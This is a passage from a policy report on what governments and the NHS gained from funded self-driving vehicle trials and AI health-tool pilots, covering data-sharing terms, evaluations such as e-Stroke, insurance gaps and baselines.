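| An existing regulator | Has expertise and legal powers | May lack staff, or belong to the same department |
| An outside reviewer from a panel | Independent of the company | May want more work from the funder |
| The insurer | Loses its own money after a crash | Cares only about harms it covers, up to the policy limit |
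| Publication of the safety case and review | Lets anyone object | Depends on somebody reading it, and leaves out secrets |

For a large trial, the regulator is the best reviewer if it has the staff and sits outside the funding department. A city with one shuttle will usually have to rely on an outside reviewer. Outside reviewers can also fail. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, had signed off the work without proper scrutiny. Assigning reviewers at random and paying them a fixed fee would make them less dependent on pleasing the funder. Having a second reviewer occasionally recheck their work would help to catch carelessness.

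If the funder wants to proceed against the reviewer's advice, it should have to publish that advice and its own reasons for going ahead before the bus runs, and tell the insurer.

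## What did governments get from the self-driving trials they funded?

Governments mostly got the demonstrations they paid for and some useful data, but there is little sign that the data shaped safety rules. The fullest record comes from the United States, where the transport department required recipients of $60 million in Automated Driving System (ADS) grants to share data. Britain asked for safety arguments that officials could audit. Australia relied mainly on guidelines for permission to test.

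### Strict terms with loose definitions

The US Department of Transportation had a strong bargaining position. Eno Center for Transportation's *USDOT Announces Recipients of $60M in ADS Grants* reports 73 applications for eight awards. Five of the winning projects received less than they had requested, in most cases $7.5 million instead of almost $10 million, and all five went ahead. Some may have shrunk their plans or found money elsewhere, but bidders that accepted a cut of about a quarter might also have accepted stricter data terms.

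The terms already looked strict. In addition to the near-real-time data sharing and the marks lost for secrecy described in the first section, they required recipients to keep appropriate data accessible for at least five years after the award ended. The U.S. Department of Transportation said safety data should include incidents, exposure data, and new measures of vehicle behaviour that might reveal a problem before a crash.

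The department then left most of the definitions to the bidders. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ADS Grant Pre-Award Frequently Asked Questions*, one bidder pointed out that "operational" data could include cabin temperature, and asked which data points the department required. The department replied that it had no priority list and encouraged applicants to make proposals. Another bidder asked whether "near real time" meant milliseconds or days. The department answered that uploads might come minutes, days, weeks or months apart, depending on the data.

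Each winner had to accept a data-sharing agreement before the award, but the department based that agreement on the winner's own draft plan, and the two sides could settle the specific data elements later. Bidders could also leave a subcontractor unnamed and choose the company after the award.

All eight projects could have reported miles driven, incidents, takeovers and software versions in a common format, whatever else they recorded. There was a case for flexibility beyond that. The projects included lorries driving in convoy, shuttles for hospital patients and cars passing through roadworks, so one long list of fields would have suited none of them well, and few officials in early 2019 had worked with this kind of data.

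The reporting duties had a gap too. Recipients had to summarise complications "specifically outside the ADS" in their final evaluation, such as those involving pedestrians, infrastructure and other vehicles, but this requirement did not expressly cover failures of the automated driving system (ADS) itself. Recipients also chose their own evaluation criteria, so a project could leave out takeovers and still follow its plan.

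The department's answers on secrecy gave companies another reason for caution. It said it would protect data if the company explained how release would cause "substantial competitive harm". In June 2019, before the department announced the winners, the *Argus Leader* ruling described earlier replaced that test with one easier to meet. But state and local disclosure laws still applied, and if a city released a file under its own law, the department would stop treating the file as confidential.

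### What the eight projects released

The U.S. Department of Transportation invites readers of its project directory, *ADS Demonstration Grants*, to "access their collected data". The directory lists a data portal for four of the eight projects. The projects' own pages provide some other ways to get the data.

| Recipient and project | Federal grant | Data or code offered to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
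| University of Iowa, rural roads | $7.0 million | Public portal, with registration for the detailed tools |
| Virginia Tech, highway driving and emergency services | $7.5 million | Project portal |
| Virginia Tech, trucking fleets | $7.5 million | Dataset in the university's repository |
| Texas A&M, rural roads without detailed maps | $7.1 million | Portal listed as "in development" |
| DriveOhio, rural vans and lorries | $7.5 million | Code repository, and cloud storage for researchers |
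| Pennsylvania's transport department, roadworks | $8.4 million | Code repository, and a link to a data system |
| Contra Costa, shuttles and a smart motorway | $7.5 million | A form for requesting data |
| Detroit, shuttle for older and disabled people | $7.5 million | None listed in the directory |

The four recipients with portals in the directory are all universities, and the four without are all public agencies. Universities have repositories and staff who publish data routinely, which probably explains much of the difference. The type of project may also matter, since the only two projects for which the directory lists neither data nor code, Contra Costa and Detroit, used company-run shuttles to carry members of the public. Eight projects are too few to separate these explanations, but a funder should expect to have more trouble getting data when a company operates the service.

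The directory is also out of date. It lists Detroit's shuttle as still in design, although the city launched it in June 2024 and was preparing for its last rides a year later, according to City of Detroit's *As Accessibili-D AV mobility shuttle nears end of successful 1-year trial* (2025). The "in development" label on the Texas A&M portal may be outdated too. This is a small failing, but it makes data harder to find, and the funder could keep the directory current at very little cost.

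It is hard to tell from the project pages whether other promises were kept. PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project* says that the team will store mapping, vehicle and safety data in a cloud system "for open access by USDOT and the public", and links to it. Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Project Overview* says that datasets from its highway project "will be published" through the portal. The link and the promise are both weaker evidence of delivery than a file that an outsider has opened and analysed.

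Recipients must keep their data accessible for five years after their award ends, and that period is not over yet. Ohio's data should remain accessible until at least 2029, and Contra Costa's for longer. The department told applicants to budget for storage, but the grants reimburse costs and eventually close. After that, the recipient has to keep paying for a server it may no longer need for its own projects. A funder that wants the data to last could host it or pay for the whole period in advance.

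### Iowa's portal

The University of Iowa came closest to the arrangement recommended in the earlier section on information. Its team drove an automated shuttle bus around a 47-mile loop of motorway, town streets, gravel and unmarked roads. *Data Sharing from ADS Testing on Rural Roadways in Iowa* (Ahmad and Carney, 2024) lists 81 drives in six phases between November 2021 and May 2023, each phase harder than the last.

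A co-pilot flagged events as they happened and marked voluntary takeovers, forced takeovers, and crashes or near crashes separately, which makes the takeover counts easier to interpret. The team also recorded the weather, the passengers' heart rates and their self-rated anxiety.

The University of Iowa's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America* says that the project is complete and the data are available. Access depends on how sensitive the data are. The portal's data dictionary defines every recorded field, and its dashboard shows total miles by road type and road condition. Registered users can search the records and replay a drive, but they must sign a usage agreement to access video of passengers.

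Iowa had an easier task than a funder of a commercial service would. Its Driving Safety Research Institute ran the drives and designed the database, so it did not have to get records from a company worried about competitors. The passengers had also agreed to take part in a study. The portal shows that controlled access is technically practical on a $7 million grant, but a shuttle company might not agree to it.

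### What Ohio learned from 15,000 miles

DriveOhio's evaluation is useful partly because it reports what went wrong. Three vans covered 3,822 miles on public roads near Athens, Ohio, 68.3% of them in automated mode. Two lorries hauled freight for 11,486 miles with automation on. DriveOhio reports no safety incidents, but says the vans' system often disengaged, especially near other traffic and pedestrians in small towns. Both the vans and the lorries had trouble starting the software, which produced many very short recordings.

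The clean record is weak evidence of safety. At the human benchmark used earlier, an average driver would have about a 94% chance of driving the same 15,308 miles without an injury crash. The vans also carried trained teams of three, who could take over when the software performed poorly.

The practical findings are more valuable, and another state could act on any of them without access to a company's code. Traffic on rural roads often moved faster than the speed limit, while traffic in towns sometimes moved more slowly than the software's target speed. The team recommended better methods for making the vans' detailed maps, so that they reflected real road conditions and speed limits. The state highway patrol asked for purple lights on the lorries to show when automation was active, and suggested that a future standard require such lights on automated vehicles.

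The lorries sent data during their trips, while the vans stored it on board and uploaded it afterwards. Both methods met the department's broad definition of near real time, and for most research a day's delay would make no difference.

### A shuttle with 311 passengers

Contra Costa's hospital shuttle was an example of the harder case, in which a public body has to pass its duties on to a company. The federal department announced the grant in 2019. In July 2023, the county authority signed its agreement with May Mobility, which supplied the vehicles and software. The first passengers rode in September 2024.

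The shuttle was supposed to take patients to appointments, but many of those had moved online during the pandemic. The partners redesigned it to help patients get medication and food, and opened an evening service to everyone.

The local bus operator, which supplied the safety drivers through a contractor, gave the frankest account of the results. Sanderson (2025), in *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Pilot*, told the operator's board that the shuttle carried 311 riders between September 2024 and June 2025. Safety drivers' pay alone came to about $706 per passenger. Monthly ridership then rose to 103 in July 2025, and costs for the whole pilot stayed below the original projection of $2.7 million. Sanderson called the pilot a valuable learning experience, "if not entirely successful by traditional transit performance standards".

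The most useful lesson for other funders is about insurance. On 14 January 2025, one of the shuttles had a minor collision while driving itself. Nobody was seriously injured. May Mobility was responsible for the insurance, but the contractor's lawyers and risk managers reviewed it after the collision and concluded that the project was significantly underinsured. The gap could have left the county authority, the bus operator, the contractor and the drivers personally liable for substantial sums.

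The contractor took its drivers off the shuttles on 28 January, two weeks after the collision. The partners expected a pause of a few days, but arranging a new agreement and extra insurance from a London firm took until April, and the shuttle lost about ten weeks of service. Every organisation involved had signed or negotiated a document about its role, yet the gap in insurance emerged only after the crash. A funder could have found it for the price of a lawyer's review by requiring proof, before the first run, that the policy covered every party.

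The board paper reports riders, staff hours and cost. It says that the Contra Costa Transportation Authority and May Mobility gathered "significant AV telemetry" (readings from the vehicles), but gives no mileage or takeover rate. The public can request more information through the authority's form. A request form can be a sensible way to control access to sensitive records, but basic figures should be available without anyone having to approve a request.

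A nearby shuttle shows that a small agency can publish more. The Loop, a free automated service funded by other grants, ran on Treasure Island in San Francisco for four months from August 2023. Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency's *The Loop Final Evaluation Report* (2024) covers disengagements and incidents. The agency published it that June, early enough for other cities planning similar shuttles to use it.

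### Did the data inform any rules?

The American department wanted data for "safety analysis and rulemaking". It listed questions it hoped the projects would help answer, such as which measures best capture the risk of automated driving and how to set a baseline for the safety of human drivers. Its directory of the projects does not name a rule that drew on their results. Contra Costa's data page describes the benefit as yet to come, stating that the data "will help" identify issues relevant to federal rules.

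Officials may have learned from the projects in ways that left no public record. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* reports that two of the department's centres of expertise gave recipients technical support and arranged for them to exchange lessons on testing in live roadworks. This contact was useful, but mainly to the people running trials, and it is weak evidence that anyone analysed the data for a safety standard.

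Researchers outside the teams that made the recordings have put them to some use. The American Center for Mobility's *ACM collaborates with Michigan Tech and City of Detroit on research* describes a machine-learning tool for finding unusual and dangerous situations, built with more than 83 hours of road data from Detroit's shuttle route. Students analysed Ohio's disengagements, as the first section described.

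The programme's design made its results hard to use more widely. An analyst who wanted to compare forced takeovers in Iowa, Ohio and Detroit would first have to check whether the three teams defined the term the same way. Data on how a prototype failed are also of little use for judging a commercial robotaxi. Ohio's vans ran a prototype version of Apollo, an open-source driving system, which often switched itself off. By the time DriveOhio reported in 2024, Waymo was already carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Findings about poor maps and unmarked roads stay useful for longer, though.

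The directory records no case in which a government withheld a payment or ended a grant over missing data, so enforcement remains untested. The terms are so loose that a breach would be hard to identify. A recipient that uploaded data once a month could claim to have shared it in near real time, and one that omitted near misses could say that its plan never included them.

### The SMART grants and the reports nobody analysed

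SMART, the transport technology programme from the first section, shows more clearly what can happen after the reports arrive, but it offers only indirect evidence about self-driving trials. The recipients were public bodies, and only two of the 135 selected projects mainly used coordinated automation, the category closest to self-driving. Those two projects received $3.9 million of the $289 million awarded. Most of the money went to projects such as road sensors, traffic signals and drones.

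GAO's *Transportation Demonstration Grants* (2026) reports that 31 of the 59 projects in the first round had finished by September 2025, and 15 of those had sent in a final report. The other 16 were not necessarily late, because recipients had 90 days after a project ended to file. The department told the auditors, whose work ended in March 2026, that it had collected information but had not analysed it to identify lessons.

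Officials said they intended to analyse the results once more reports arrived, but could not describe how. They warned that comparisons would be difficult because the projects differed in location and technology, and because each recipient had set its own goals and measures. The department had approved this approach, but it also required every recipient to submit an evaluation plan within 90 days of starting, and could have used those plans to agree a few common measures.

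Staffing was part of the problem. All the programme's original staff had left, and the team had four members in September 2025, two of them new. Officials told GAO that they had concentrated on awarding grants and supporting recipients. A team that small can easily spend all its time on the next competition and leave reports unread, because only late awards draw complaints.

The department also passed up a good opportunity to enforce reporting. SMART had two stages, and only the 59 recipients of a small first grant could compete for a larger second one. Twenty-eight applied. The department could have required a complete final report from each applicant, but it announced eight second-stage awards, worth $85.5 million, in December 2024, before many of the first-stage projects had finished. Forty-seven of the 59 recipients had asked for more time, and the department chose not to delay the successful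 projects by waiting for their reports.

In February 2026, Congress moved the programme's remaining $204.9 million to other purposes. The department can still require the reports it is owed, but it can no longer offer recipients another round of funding. GAO recommended a plan for learning lessons, and the department has agreed to produce one.

The grants may still have been worthwhile. Nashville used one to install laser sensors at junctions, then changed its signal timings and added pedestrian warnings. City officials told GAO that near misses with pedestrians had fallen at the selected junctions. All 17 recipients that GAO interviewed described benefits, though recipients have reason to speak well of a programme that pays them. Nashville clearly learned something from its project, but the department had no process for checking such lessons and sharing them with other cities.

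An older federal programme suggests that a legal duty to report can help. The Federal Highway Administration posts an annual report on grants for advanced transport technology, with performance measures, lessons and findings on safety and mobility. The edition with information up to March 2025 covers projects funded from 2016 to 2021. Congress required lessons from SMART too, but the older programme's report is due every year, so outsiders can notice when one is missing.

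### Britain asked for safety arguments

British funders put more emphasis on safety. The Commercialising Connected and Automated Mobility competition, which opened in 2022, required recipients to have their safety cases audited with the transport department. In February 2023, the government announced seven projects sharing £81 million of public and industry money. They ranged from automated lorries in Sunderland to a bus service across the Forth Road Bridge near Edinburgh.

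An audit of this kind requires somebody in government to read the document, which did not reliably happen with the American grants. It also comes at the right time, while the company still wants permission to begin. Its weakness is that the judgement covers only one trial and may never reach the public or the next applicant.

The same terms required much less on evaluation, for which each applicant had to allow about three working days. That is enough time for interviews and a questionnaire, but far too little to define near misses, clean the logs and prepare records that an analyst could combine with those of six other projects. A company that did the minimum would have helped officials evaluate the spending but taught them little new about the vehicles.

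The operator Stagecoach ended the Forth bus service in February 2025 because too few passengers used it. This important result became public without any data clause. Other bus companies can learn from it, but it does not show how often the safety driver had to intervene.

Innovate UK's more recent competition, CAM Pathfinder, asked bidders how they would publish a summary of their safety case. The British code of practice had only recommended publishing one. But asking bidders about publication is weaker than requiring it. A bidder's answer is binding only if it becomes part of the grant agreement, and a vague answer may lose the bidder only a few marks. Innovate UK could fix this by withholding the first payment until the summary is online.

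Earlier projects had already shown that companies could publish safety summaries. Summaries exist for StreetWise, a trial of self-driving cars in south London, and for the Smart Mobility Living Lab (SMLL), a test site on London's public roads. TRL took part in both, and its safety business gave it more reason than most companies to publish this kind of information. The two summaries are therefore not enough evidence that a start-up would publish one without being asked.

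Local people can learn from such summaries which hazards the team considered and how it planned to control them. The summaries also weaken the claim that any safety disclosure would give away the software. But a safety case written before a trial contains predictions, and readers need to know whether those predictions held. If the team expected one takeover per hundred miles, it should later publish the actual rate beside that figure. A funder could require this in a second edition of the document, which would take the company little work because it already has both numbers.

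### Australia relied on guidelines

In Australia, the main shared expectations for trials come from guidelines that the states and territories use to decide whether to permit them. Governments fund trials separately and less regularly, as Victoria's occasional grants show. A company can therefore get permission, road access and money from different offices, none of which is responsible for collecting the results.

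The National Transport Commission, which writes the guidelines, reviewed them in 2020 and issued a revised edition that December. The review covered the purpose of trials and the sharing of their results, among other subjects. Whether a trial has useful results to share depends on its purpose. A company that sets out to learn whether its shuttle can turn right across traffic without help has to count the attempts and failures, and another state can use the answer. If the company only wants to "demonstrate" the shuttle, it can meet that goal just by running it, which leaves no finding to share.

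Guidelines can encourage a company to state such an objective, but they do not give a funder a right to the data. In 2024, Australia's federal government consulted on a national safety law for automated vehicles, which would apply to companies with or without public money. Until such a law takes effect, Australian funders have to set their own data terms, and each state has to write them into its own permits or grants.

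### What regulators get without paying

Robotaxi companies give regulators a lot of data because they cannot operate without a permit. In California, they report trips and mileage to the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the filings, counts 4.5 million trip-level records for the second quarter of 2026. Some of those records may not be completed trips, and some figures in the published files are redacted or missing. Even so, the commission receives far more operating data in three months than Contra Costa's hospital shuttle could generate in a decade.

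Crash reporting is also broader. Federal regulators have published crash records for automated vehicles since July 2021 as downloadable spreadsheets. California posts individual collision reports, some with passages redacted. Every company that runs such vehicles must report, so the records do not come only from funding recipients with good results.

According to Haile (2026), in *Advancing Accessible Autonomous Mobility*, California's 2026 rules require a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations before a company can remove the driver. Companies must start with safety drivers and complete 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. In their whole deployment, Ohio's three vans covered less than 8% of the 50,000 miles, and its two lorries covered about 2% of the 500,000.

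The same rules deal with practical problems that a grant agreement might overlook. Remote operators must have a two-way link with a response time of 30 seconds. Emergency services can order automated vehicles out of an area, and the vehicles must leave within two minutes. Because the requirements cover the whole state, a city does not have to negotiate them with each shuttle company.

Regulators can also enforce their demands more credibly than funders can, since cancelling a shuttle grant mostly hurts the city that wanted the shuttle. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The department said the company had misrepresented information about its technology's safety. The suspension stopped the service at once, and a permit was worth far more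 to Cruise than any of the ADS grants would have been. In 2024, Cruise also agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports.

The information governments get through permits is limited. Regulators collect what they need to oversee a service, and many of the disengagement reports filed in California are vague, as earlier sections described. Crash records show where vehicles collided but leave out the many near misses. Companies also choose profitable places to operate, so their filings contain little about gravel roads, small towns or passengers who need help boarding.

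The ADS grants were most useful on these subjects. Iowa recorded forced takeovers on unmarked roads, with video and the passengers' reactions. Ohio found that rural speed limits caused problems for its maps and for traffic. In Contra Costa, four organisations shared responsibility for one vehicle and none of them checked the insurance. A funder in a state with strong reporting rules gains little by paying for crash counts and mileage that a company must file anyway. It can instead use its leverage to require every project to record near misses, reasons for takeovers and access for neglected passengers in the same way.

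## What did health services get from the AI pilots they funded?

Unlike the American road grants, the English health service's pilots had an outside evaluator for each of the most mature AI products. But the evaluators joined after the companies had settled their plans, and most English stroke hospitals were using AI software before the final results on it came out.

The main programme was the AI in Health and Care Award, which ran from 2020 to 2024. It was part of the NHS AI Lab, a national effort to speed up the safe use of AI in health and social care. The award had invested over £102 million in 86 projects by early 2024, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)* (2024), the contract for an evaluation of the whole Lab.

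### How the award worked

NHS England, the body that oversees the health service, describes four phases, based on how ready a product was for use.

| Phase | What the award paid for | What this might mean for a fracture-detection tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design, training and feasibility tests | Training the software on old X-rays |
| 2 | Further development and clinical validation | Comparing its answers with those of expert radiologists |
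| 3 | First use in real care | Running it in one emergency department |
| 4 | Use at several sites, with an evaluation | Running it in ten hospitals and measuring what changes |

Companies usually led the projects, so funders could impose conditions on them directly, without relying on another partner to pass the conditions on. This shifted the difficulty to the hospitals, which held the patient data and had to change how their staff worked. Some lacked the capacity or motivation to take part.

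The programme commissioned independent evaluations of 13 Phase 4 products. They included software that reads mammograms, a home urine test for kidney disease and a system that predicts which patients will miss appointments. Eight teams, mostly from universities and NHS bodies, did the work. They examined each product in eight areas:

- safety: what could go wrong, and how the hospital managed the risk
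- accuracy: how often the product was right in real use
- effectiveness: whether care or patients' health improved
- value: what it cost and saved
- fit with sites: whether it met local needs and was acceptable to staff and patients
- implementation: what helped or hindered its introduction
- feasibility of scaling up: whether it could work in hospitals with other computer systems
- sustainability: whether pricing, updates and support would last

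Many of the evaluations were also written mainly for NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use. Before each evaluation began, a NICE assessment identified gaps in the evidence, and the evaluators designed their study to fill them. An advisory group that included NICE and the national screening committee then checked the design. The American road programmes had no equivalent step, which helps to explain why nobody was ready to analyse their reports when they arrived.

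The teams were also supposed to check whether some groups of patients fared worse, but they did so inconsistently. By NHS England's tally, all 13 evaluations included questions about the economic case, nine about accuracy, and only two about whether access or results varied between groups of patients.

### Evaluators joined after the plans were set

The programme commissioned the evaluations after it had chosen the winning projects. By then, the companies had decided where and how to deploy their products, which limited the evaluators' choice of sites, the time for collecting data and the scope for randomisation. Only two of the 13 evaluations were designed as randomised trials. Most of the others compared results before and after a hospital adopted the product.

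NHS England defends the simpler designs because they let companies update their software during the study. Some hospitals also had the product already, so nobody could assign them to go without it. These are good reasons for some products, but a funder that brings in the evaluator before choosing sites can at least find out whether randomisation is possible.

One evaluation of software for chest images was meant to compare four hospitals that used the tool with four that did not. When only two of the four user hospitals had joined, the team found that they were sending fewer images than expected and that doctors weren't using the results to guide care. The team switched to comparing the software's answers with past decisions, and planned to ask 60 clinicians how they would act if they disagreed with it. The new design could show whether the tool was accurate, but not whether it helped patients.

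Companies, hospitals and evaluators disagreed about who should supply the records and who should anonymise them, which caused further delay. NHS England now advises allowing at least two years for a study at several sites, including several months to measure care before the product arrives and several more for staff to get used to it.

Using outside evaluators was still worthwhile, because they found things a hospital would not have learned from the company's figures. Some measured a different accuracy from the one the company reported, and some identified ways to improve the algorithm.

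### How many of the results are public?

At least two of the 13 evaluations have public results. One covers e-Stroke, which helps doctors interpret stroke patients' brain scans, and the other covers DERM, which examines images of skin lesions for signs of cancer. Part of a third evaluation is also public. *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* reports interviews about Veye, a tool that looks for possible cancers in lung scans.

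Other evaluations may be available in journals or on company websites, but the funder has not made them easy to find. NHS England's *Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Care Award* describes the 13 studies and links to general lessons, but it doesn't give results for any product. A single page listing each product, its evaluator and its final report would cost almost nothing.

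Hospital managers choosing between AI products need results for each product, and general lessons are a poor substitute. In *Lessons From the NHS AI Awards*, Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues drew on their experience of evaluating several tools at King's College London. They found that many performed well on their own but caused problems in use, for example by creating "unsustainable additional workload". Their summary doesn't identify which tools caused these problems.

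The DERM evaluation is available in full from the University of Surrey. It covered 9,649 patients at four NHS sites between February 2022 and April 2023, and included a check on whether the developers had followed good machine-learning practice. In England, about 6% of urgent skin-cancer referrals are cancer, so a tool that safely rules out harmless lesions could free many appointments. At that rate, about 580 of the patients in the evaluation would have had cancer, which is enough to estimate the overall miss rate fairly well but probably too few to measure it in smaller groups, such as people with dark skin.

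### What the stroke evaluation found

The e-Stroke evaluation has the most detailed public results. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, examines whether the software helped more patients get a thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. The study used a national stroke register to compare 26 hospitals that adopted the software for the evaluation with the other 81 in England that admit stroke patients.

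| Share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% | 100% |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | 62.5% |

Thrombectomy was becoming more common everywhere, so leaving out the second row would make it look as if the software had doubled the treatment rate. If the evaluation hospitals had followed the national trend, their rate would have risen to about 3.7%, so at most 0.9 percentage points of the increase looks specific to them. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

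This estimate could be too low or too high. By the end of the later period, 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals were also using AI stroke software from Brainomix, which makes e-Stroke, or a competitor. If the software works, it would have raised their rates too, hiding part of its effect. But the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random, and taking part in an evaluation may have led them to improve stroke care in other ways.

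The researchers also compared patients within the 26 hospitals. Those whose scans went through the software were more likely to have a thrombectomy (5.9% against 3.4%). Among patients who had to move to another hospital for the procedure, those whose scans went through the software left the first hospital about an hour sooner. But doctors may have used the software more often when they already suspected a treatable clot. After the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike, the odds of thrombectomy were 29% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5% to 58%). Deaths in hospital were equally common in both groups.

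The study could not show whether patients were less disabled months later, because the register had six-month follow-up data for only 22.6% of them. A funder could have paid hospitals to collect this data.

The paper also shows that an evaluation can be independent in some respects but not others. According to Nagaratnam and colleagues, the outside evaluator and clinicians independent of the company did the analysis, and only three named researchers, none of them from Brainomix, had direct access to the raw data. But four authors were Brainomix employees with share options, and three of them helped conceive or design the study. Restricting access to the data protects the analysis, but the company can still influence the choice of research questions. A funder could let the company comment on the design and correct factual errors, but leave authorship to the evaluator.

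### Did the results change guidance or purchasing?

NICE recommended e-Stroke and a rival product in early 2024, before the final evaluation came out. Pharmaphorum's *NICE backs two AIs for stroke diagnosis in NHS* reports that NICE allowed hospitals to use them while researchers gathered more evidence, because it was unclear whether the software itself had improved access to treatment. The final evaluation addresses that question, but NICE still lists its last review as May 2024.

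Most of the comparison hospitals had adopted AI software by February 2023, more than a year and a half before Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley's *Final evaluation report of e-Stroke* (2024) appeared. eWeek's *Half of Stroke Patients in England Recover With AI-Powered Care* quotes NHS England's clinical director for stroke as saying that every stroke centre in England now uses such software. The final results therefore came too late to influence most decisions to buy it. They can still help hospitals decide whether to renew a contract and how to use the software, since the benefit was larger in hospitals without thrombectomy specialists.

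For skin cancer, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) conditionally recommended DERM, again while more evidence is gathered. NICE issued it two years after the DERM evaluation stopped collecting data. The order of events was better in this case, but it doesn't show how much weight NICE gave to the award's evaluation.

Many companies expected a good evaluation to lead to national adoption. For *Beyond the pilot phase*, Patil and Stavropoulou (2026) interviewed 18 people from 11 companies funded by two national schemes, which the paper does not name. The older scheme aimed to support national roll-out, but none of its six companies had a national roll-out plan after its pilot, and two had stopped operating in Britain.

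One company said it had delivered everything it promised, then learned that officials now wanted a randomised trial. Another said its evaluators had not published their report more than a year after the project ended. These are the companies' own accounts, and a firm whose product disappointed has reason to blame the process. Still, a funder could avoid the first complaint by agreeing with NICE, before the award, what evidence would be enough for a recommendation.

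### Missing baselines at the AI Lab

In 2024, five years after the Lab's launch, the health department paid the University of Edinburgh to evaluate the whole Lab. The researchers reviewed 1,021 documents, interviewed 85 people and observed 12 meetings. Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025) reports that they found "considerable progress" in supporting new products and learning how to introduce them. But they also found that hospitals had struggled to adopt AI more widely, partly because it was unclear how to buy it.

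The most serious gap was in baselines, the measurements of how a service performs before a product arrives. Cresswell and Taylor, who worked on the evaluation, write that many of the Lab's projects had none, which limited what could be firmly concluded about impact or return on investment. The stroke study avoided this problem only because a national register was already recording thrombectomies. A hospital that installs scheduling software without first counting missed appointments can't reliably reconstruct the figure afterwards, especially if it has changed how it records them.

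Even with a register, the choice of baseline matters. According to NeuroNews' *Report finds improved thrombectomy access at NHS hospitals using Brainomix's AI technology*, an interim report on e-Stroke put the treatment rate at hospitals using it more than 55% above the national average, "having been the same at baseline". But in the final paper, the same hospitals started ahead of the others, at 2.3% against 1.6%. A funder should therefore have the evaluator set the baseline period and comparison group in writing before the product goes live.

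The Lab's aims also changed. Cresswell and Williams (2026), in *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, compared the Lab with two earlier NHS technology programmes and found that in all three, ministers and managers changed, objectives drifted, and officials launched the programmes too quickly to measure the starting point. The Lab's budget shrank from £250 million to £143.5 million after a spending review, and the pandemic disrupted its work. When a programme's aims change, evaluators have to decide whether to judge it by the original aims or the later ones. A dated record of the changes would let them do both.

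The evaluation was also largely retrospective, so it could do little to improve projects while they ran. The department set stricter payment terms for the evaluators than the public record shows it setting for companies. Under the contract, it would pay for the strategy and interim reports only after the Lab's team had signed them off as satisfactory. Tying payment to reports is sensible, but this arrangement gave the team under evaluation a say in whether its evaluators were paid. There is no sign that the arrangement softened the final report, which was critical in places. Even so, it would be better for a finance or audit office to sign off the reports.

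NHS England's account of the award records changes to evaluation plans when hospitals withdrew or used a product less than expected. It records no case in which the programme withheld money from a company, so enforcement is untested. Cresswell and Williams studied earlier programmes, including one that paid selected hospitals to become digital leaders and released central support only when the hospitals showed progress.

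### How firm is the £44 million saving?

The best-known figure from the Edinburgh evaluation is an estimated saving of over £44 million from one tool that helped doctors make urgent treatment decisions. The estimate covers 150,000 patients, or about £290 per patient. The project cost £1.25 million, so the estimated saving is about 35 times the cost.

The figure is an estimate from one project, not money the health service has actually gained. It also came from a favourable sample. NHS Arden & GEM's *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* explains that its economists concentrated on the more mature products, whose benefits they could estimate with confidence. Products with no baseline or disappointing results were less likely to be given an estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it is less than a third of the Lab's budget, so it can't show that the programme as a whole paid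 for itself.

The evaluators' public summaries do not name the tool. Their description fits e-Stroke but could fit another product. If it is e-Stroke, the stroke study allows a rough check. An extra 0.9 percentage points of 150,000 patients is about 1,300 more thrombectomies, so each would have to save about £34,000. That is plausible if patients who recover better need less care for years, but it assumes that the software caused the whole difference and relies on savings that are mostly still to come.

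Oxford's own evaluation of e-Stroke put the financial benefit much lower, at 1.25 to 1.4 times the cost of implementing the software. If both figures describe the same tool, they must be based on different costs, savings or time periods. *The Cost-Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence Software for Stroke Imaging*, by Naylor, Wyrtzen and colleagues, estimated that e-Stroke would save money and improve health. Three of its four authors worked for Brainomix, and the size of the benefit depended heavily on how they modelled the long term. But they made the model available to download, so a sceptical hospital can change the assumptions. Funders should ask for a downloadable model whenever a pilot reports a saving.

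### Who gains from patient data?

The stroke study shows that an evaluation can use sensitive records without giving them to the company. The register replaced patients' names with codes, and an independent group approved access for the study. Other researchers have to apply to the register's owner. By contrast, *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, by Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, draws on another study that the award funded and says only that its data "are not shared". Interview transcripts may be hard to anonymise, but a funder should require either a way for approved researchers to get access or a reason for refusing it.

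Rules on data access work only if the hospital knows what it is sending. A medical director told Patil and Stavropoulou that sites had handed over three times as much data as they were supposed to, and had "very poor sight" of what they were sharing. An automatic check that rejects any field outside the agreement would have caught the extra data.

The companies gained more than money from these pilots. Those in Patil and Stavropoulou's study said they got good publicity and improved their products using feedback from NHS staff. In some of the award's evaluations, companies could retrain their algorithms while the evaluation was under way, which strengthens the hospitals' claim to a share of the return.

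English policy recognises this claim in general terms. In its 2019 principles on data partnerships, the Department of Health and Social Care told NHS organisations to agree fair terms and avoid exclusive deals over raw data, but it did not set a price or a share. NHS England's lessons from the award cover access to data but not later sales, so each hospital negotiates alone with a company that has done many such deals.

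| Form of return | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price for pilot hospitals | Simple, and starts at once | Worth nothing if the company leaves the country |
| Royalty on sales | Pays more if the product succeeds | The company's sales figures need checking |
| Shares in the company | Covers all its products | May become worthless |
| Free use of the improved product | Benefits patients directly | The hospital still pays for staff and computers |

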